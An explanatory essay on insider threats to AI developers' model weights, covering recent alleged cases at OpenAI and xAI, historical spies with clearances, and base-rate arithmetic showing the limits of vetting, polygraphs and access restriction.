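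Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, and the original complaint did not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. His lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and portray him as an overly curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report.

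In late November a judge ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three friends, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors were asking the court to return him to custody on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the statement, which begins "At this time". The later allegations about recordings do not contradict the statement, but a recorder in a meeting can capture research and business plans without any access to the weights.

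A routine check of the room exposed the device, according to Antena 3. OpenAI says its AI models then helped trace it to Alfozan. There may have been earlier signs. He allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out where executives met and to look for documents about which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to NDTV. No public account suggests that these queries raised an alarm. They may not have looked strange, because Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee and hosted a round-table discussion that the Saudi communications minister attended.

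### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

xAI hired Li, an engineer with a doctorate from Stanford, in early 2024. In a civil complaint filed in August 2025, the company accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device that July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. It said he had also sold about $7 million of xAI shares.

According to the complaint, xAI discovered the copying the next month when it reviewed its security logs, and Li then admitted that he took files and tried to hide it. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues and does not decide whether the claims are true.

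xAI does not claim that Li joined in order to steal. If its account is correct, he took the files more than a year after he was hired, and no reference or criminal record from early 2024 could have revealed a plan that he had not yet made. Selling shares and changing jobs are also ordinary behaviour in Silicon Valley. Cancelling his accounts when he resigned would have come too late, since he allegedly took the files before he gave notice.

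In all three cases, the employer discovered the actual or alleged conduct through monitoring, a search or a review of logs. Brandon Pugh, a cybersecurity policy specialist, told Axios in 2024 that insider theft is hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". OpenAI used a camera only after it had found the first recorder.

### Spies and leakers who held clearances

AI companies' checks may be shallow, so these three cases are weak evidence of what a thorough investigation could achieve. The four Americans in the table below all held Top Secret clearances. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow, and Jack Teixeira posted classified documents in an online chat group. All three pleaded guilty. Edward Snowden gave journalists documents about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). He faces criminal charges but has not stood trial, and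 his supporters regard him as a whistleblower.

| Person | Joined | Conduct began | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | CIA, 1962 | 1985 | Investigators matched his bank deposits with his meetings with a Soviet official; arrest in 1994 |
| Hanssen | FBI, 1976 | 1979 | The FBI bought a file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer; arrest in 2001 |
| Snowden | CIA, 2006; later an NSA contractor | 2012, according to a congressional committee | He revealed his own identity in 2013 |
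| Teixeira | Air National Guard, 2019 | 2022 | The documents spread to other websites; arrest in 2023 |

Aldrich Ames began spying 23 years after he joined the CIA, so even a perfect background investigation when he was hired in 1962 could not have discovered it. He also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was working for Moscow. The FBI never gave Robert Hanssen a polygraph test in his 25 years there.

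Snowden is harder to classify because he had worked in intelligence for years before he took the documents, but he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he accepted his last job, with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, to gather evidence of the NSA's surveillance. A new employer that relies on an existing clearance can miss a change in someone's intentions since the last investigation.

Teixeira showed more warning signs. Prosecutors said his school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make threats. He still received a clearance. In 2022 his superiors caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop looking up material he did not need for his job. An Air Force investigation later found that some of those superiors had deliberately not reported everything they knew.

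People close to Ames and Hanssen had also raised concerns. A CIA colleague reported Ames's sudden wealth in 1989, after he had bought a $540,000 house with cash, but the agency took years to examine his finances properly. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in 1990 that he suspected Hanssen of spying, but the FBI did not follow up. Both agencies received a correct warning years before the arrest. They probably also received many mistaken warnings about other people, which nobody remembers because they came to nothing.

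### How many insiders join intending harm

Two large collections of cases show whether these histories are typical. One comes from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, which has studied Americans who have spied against their country since 1947. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), part of a series, covered 173 people, and a 2017 update raised the total to 209.

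Among the spies who started after 1990, 37 percent had no security clearance, and the other 63 percent had passed some form of government vetting. The 63 percent doesn't measure how often vetting fails, because spies mostly need a clearance to reach anything worth stealing, and millions of people with clearances never spied.

Two thirds of the post-1990 group volunteered, so their first contact with a foreign government often came after they had decided to help it. In those cases, an investigator looking for earlier suspicious contacts would have found none. About 80 percent received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth, which finally helped to catch Ames, could have exposed at most a fifth of the group. Herbig also found more foreign ties and divided loyalties in this group than among earlier spies. This is a good reason to ask about such ties, but far too many innocent people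 have them for them to count as proof.

The PERSEREC figures also give a rough idea of how rare known spies are. The 2008 study covered 61 years and found an average of fewer than three new spies a year. About 4 million people are now enrolled in the American government's continuous vetting system. If enrollment had always been that high, the rate would be less than one known spy per million people each year. The true rate is higher, because the number of vetted people has changed over time and some spies were never caught, but it would still be tiny even if investigators had missed nine out of ten spies.

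Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised organizations on security, examined a wider range of misconduct in its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). The study covered about 120 British cases, including fraud and leaks as well as espionage. Only 6 percent of the insiders had joined intending to abuse their access, while 76 percent decided to do so after joining, without being recruited by anyone. The rest included employees whom others had recruited or exploited.

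Six percent of 120 is about seven people. A hiring check that recognized every applicant with hostile intentions would have stopped those seven and let in the other 113. A check that recognized half of them would have stopped three or four. Hiring checks can do somewhat better, because they may also turn away people with a history of dishonesty who have no plan yet. CPNI found that insiders exploited poor pre-employment screening, among other weaknesses.

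The 6 percent figure could be far too low for a target such as model weights, because well-prepared infiltrators rarely appear in collections of known cases. Suppose an infiltrator is only a tenth as likely to be caught as any other insider. The seven known infiltrators would then represent 70 actual infiltrators for every 113 other insiders, or 38 percent of the total. Most insiders would still have turned after joining, but a developer that expects to attract foreign intelligence services would be unwise to consider infiltrators a minor problem.

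### The polygraph and 10,000 employees

Case studies start with people who are known to have done harm, but an employer has to predict who will do harm in a large group where almost everybody is honest. The base rate is the share of people in a screened group who have the trait the screening looks for. When it is very low, most of the people that even an accurate test flags are false positives, meaning trustworthy people flagged by mistake.

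The best-known example comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council study for the Department of Energy, which was then using polygraphs on staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed that if an examiner compared a random spy with a random innocent employee, the spy would look more deceptive 90 percent of the time. The council thought this was better than polygraph screening could achieve in practice.

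The examiner still has to choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The council calculated the results for a strict threshold, which catches most spies, and a lenient one, which protects innocent employees:

| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
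| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

With the strict threshold, the employer would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the lenient one, it would investigate only 41, but eight spies would keep their access and could point to a polygraph test they had passed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test can reduce both.

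The council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Private AI developers generally can't require these tests, but the same arithmetic applies to interviews, psychological assessments and software that scores employees' behaviour.

### 500 employees and one insider

Suppose an AI developer has 500 employees with access to model weights, and one of them is an insider. The developer uses a check that catches half of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and no developer has published real ones.

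The check has an even chance of flagging the insider, which counts as 0.5 expected true alarms. It also flags 5 percent of the other 499 people, or about 25. Of roughly 25.5 people flagged on average, 0.5 are insiders, which is about 2 percent. The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are insiders = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate (1 in 500, or 0.002), *s* is the share of insiders the check catches (0.5), and *f* is the share of honest people it wrongly flags (0.05). The top of the fraction is 0.001 and the bottom is 0.0509, which again gives about 2 percent.

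A flagged employee is about ten times as likely to be an insider as a randomly chosen one, but a company that treated the flag as a verdict would be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Passing is even less informative. About 1 in 950 of the people who pass would be an insider, compared with 1 in 500 before the check.

Even if the check caught more insiders, most of the people it flagged would still be honest. If it caught every insider but still flagged 5 percent of honest staff, only about 4 percent of the people flagged would be insiders. Halving the false positives instead would have the same effect. For half of the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 1,000.

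The check is much more useful when there is already a reason for concern. Suppose a colleague reports that an engineer has been asking for files unrelated to their work, and one in ten people reported in this way is an insider. With *b* at 0.1, about 53 percent of the people flagged by the same check would be insiders. Similarly, drug tests at nuclear power plants were positive far more often when prompted by suspicion than when done at random.

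A 1-in-500 base rate may also be too high. It is far above the rate of known spies among people with American clearances, although theft of trade secrets is probably more common than espionage. If only 1 in 5,000 people were an insider, about 0.2 percent of flags would be correct.

### Cutting access from 500 people to 50

The developer could instead ask how many of the 500 need access. If 50 do, and every employee is equally likely to be the insider, the expected number of insiders with access falls from 1 to 0.1. The table compares this with the check:

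| Policy | Expected insiders who keep access | Expected honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people with access, no check | 1 | 0 |
| 500 people with access, check | 0.5 | 25 |
| 50 people with access, no check | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50 people with access, check | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The table shows the results if everyone flagged loses access. Reducing access cuts the risk tenfold without flagging anyone, while the check halves it and flags about 25 honest people. Together, the two measures cut it twentyfold. In the smaller group, the share of flags that are correct is still about 2 percent, but two or three false alarms are much easier to investigate carefully than 25.

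The tenfold reduction depends on the risk being evenly spread, which it often isn't. That assumption is roughly right for people who turn because of a grievance or a private crisis, since these can happen to anyone. It is too optimistic for a foreign intelligence service, which will try to recruit whoever still has access. If the service can identify the 50 people who do and concentrates on them, each becomes a more likely target than before. The cut would also achieve little if the 450 people who lost access included none of the administrators who can restore it for themselves.

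### What case lists leave out

Supporters of vetting can rightly point out that a list of spies who passed their checks leaves out everyone the checks stopped. Suppose 100 people consider applying to a developer to steal its weights. Eighty give up when they learn they must appear in person and give fingerprints, 15 apply and are rejected, and five are hired. The checks have stopped 95 percent of them, but every case that reaches a newspaper involves someone who passed. If the developer had no checks and only five people had tried, the newspapers would report the same cases.

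Deterrence is a serious argument for vetting, but it is easy to overuse because someone can claim it for any check, however useless. It is most convincing for checks that make an attack harder. An intelligence service that wants to place an agent under a false name must do much more work if the employer compares fingerprints with official records. A loyalty questionnaire creates no comparable obstacle, because a liar can give the right answers. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests may deter some people and persuade others to confess, even if the machine cannot reliably detect lies. But this works only while people believe in the test, and managers who believe in it may relax their other precautions.

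Rejected applicants leave little public trace. The employer may never learn what they intended, and has no reason to announce that it nearly hired a spy. In a rare disclosure, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean workers from joining since April 2024. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many of the suspects were innocent. Still, the figure suggests that screening can stop a large, repetitive scheme whose members use similar false identities. It is weaker evidence that screening would catch an infiltrator who applies once, under a real name and with a genuine degree.

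Critics of the base-rate calculation point out that a flag can lead to a review instead of a refusal. If each of the 25 or so people flagged needed 30 hours of investigation, the reviews would take about 750 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one investigator. That would cost little compared with training a leading model.

A review can also considerably improve the odds that a flagged person is an insider. If investigators applied a further check with the same error rates to everyone flagged, it would flag 0.25 insiders and 1.25 honest people on average, so about 17 percent of those who failed both checks would be insiders. However, the two checks together would catch only a quarter of insiders. The calculation also assumes that the second check uses different evidence. If both checks treat visits to China as suspicious, the same honest traveller will fail twice.

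If an annual check wrongly flags 5 percent of honest staff at random, an employee has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be random. A check that asks about foreign contacts may repeatedly flag the same few people, such as a researcher with parents in Chengdu, while most of their colleagues are never flagged. The developer could reduce these repeated flags by recording why it cleared someone and reopening the question only if the facts change.

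The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the company does next. Keeping an engineer away from the weights for a week while someone checks an odd download is a minor inconvenience if pay and reputation are unaffected. Dismissing the engineer because of the same flag would be indefensible if 98 percent of flags are wrong. A developer might reasonably need less evidence to refuse someone a custodian's job than to dismiss an employee.

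### Which checks can find which insiders

Different types of check can find different kinds of insider: an infiltrator who joins with a plan, an employee who is recruited or coerced, a self-starter who acts alone, or an unstable or careless person. The table is a judgement based on how each check works and on the cases, because no study has tested all the checks on the same workforce.

| Check | Insiders it can find | Insiders it will probably miss |
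|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and identity documents, checked in person | Infiltrators under a false identity | Infiltrators under their own names, and everyone who turns later |
| Criminal and financial records at hiring | Self-starters with a history of fraud, unstable people with arrests, and people whose debts make them easy to recruit | Infiltrators with clean records, and first-time offenders |
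| Interviews with former managers and referees | Careless or unstable people, self-starters with a history of serious grievances, and infiltrators with a weak cover story | Infiltrators with well-prepared referees, and people whose problems begin later |
| Questions about foreign ties and outside jobs | Employees open to recruitment or coercion, and those who conceal a second job and leave a trace | Self-starters without such ties, and infiltrators who lie well |
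| Continuous record checks | Employees with new debts or arrests, who may be unstable or easier to recruit | Recruits and self-starters whose conduct leaves no official record |
| Reports from supervisors and colleagues | Unstable or careless people, and embittered self-starters | Calm infiltrators, and coerced employees who hide their fear |
| Monitoring of computers and searches of rooms | All four kinds, once they do something unusual | People who stay within their normal work or carry secrets in their heads |

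Monitoring may not catch an infiltrator until the weights have been stolen. Self-starters, who act on their own initiative, made up about three quarters of the British cases, and a developer has to depend much more on colleagues and computer logs to catch them.

Careless employees are the easiest to study, because an employer can test for carelessness directly but cannot do the same for treason. It can send staff a fake request for a password or leave a harmless USB stick in a corridor, then train the people who fall for it. These tests give quick results and cover enough people to show whether the training works.

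Coerced employees are probably the hardest to find, because they may have no debts or grievances and have good reason to behave normally. Questions about relatives can show who is exposed to threats but not who has received one, so a developer depends mostly on the employee to come forward.
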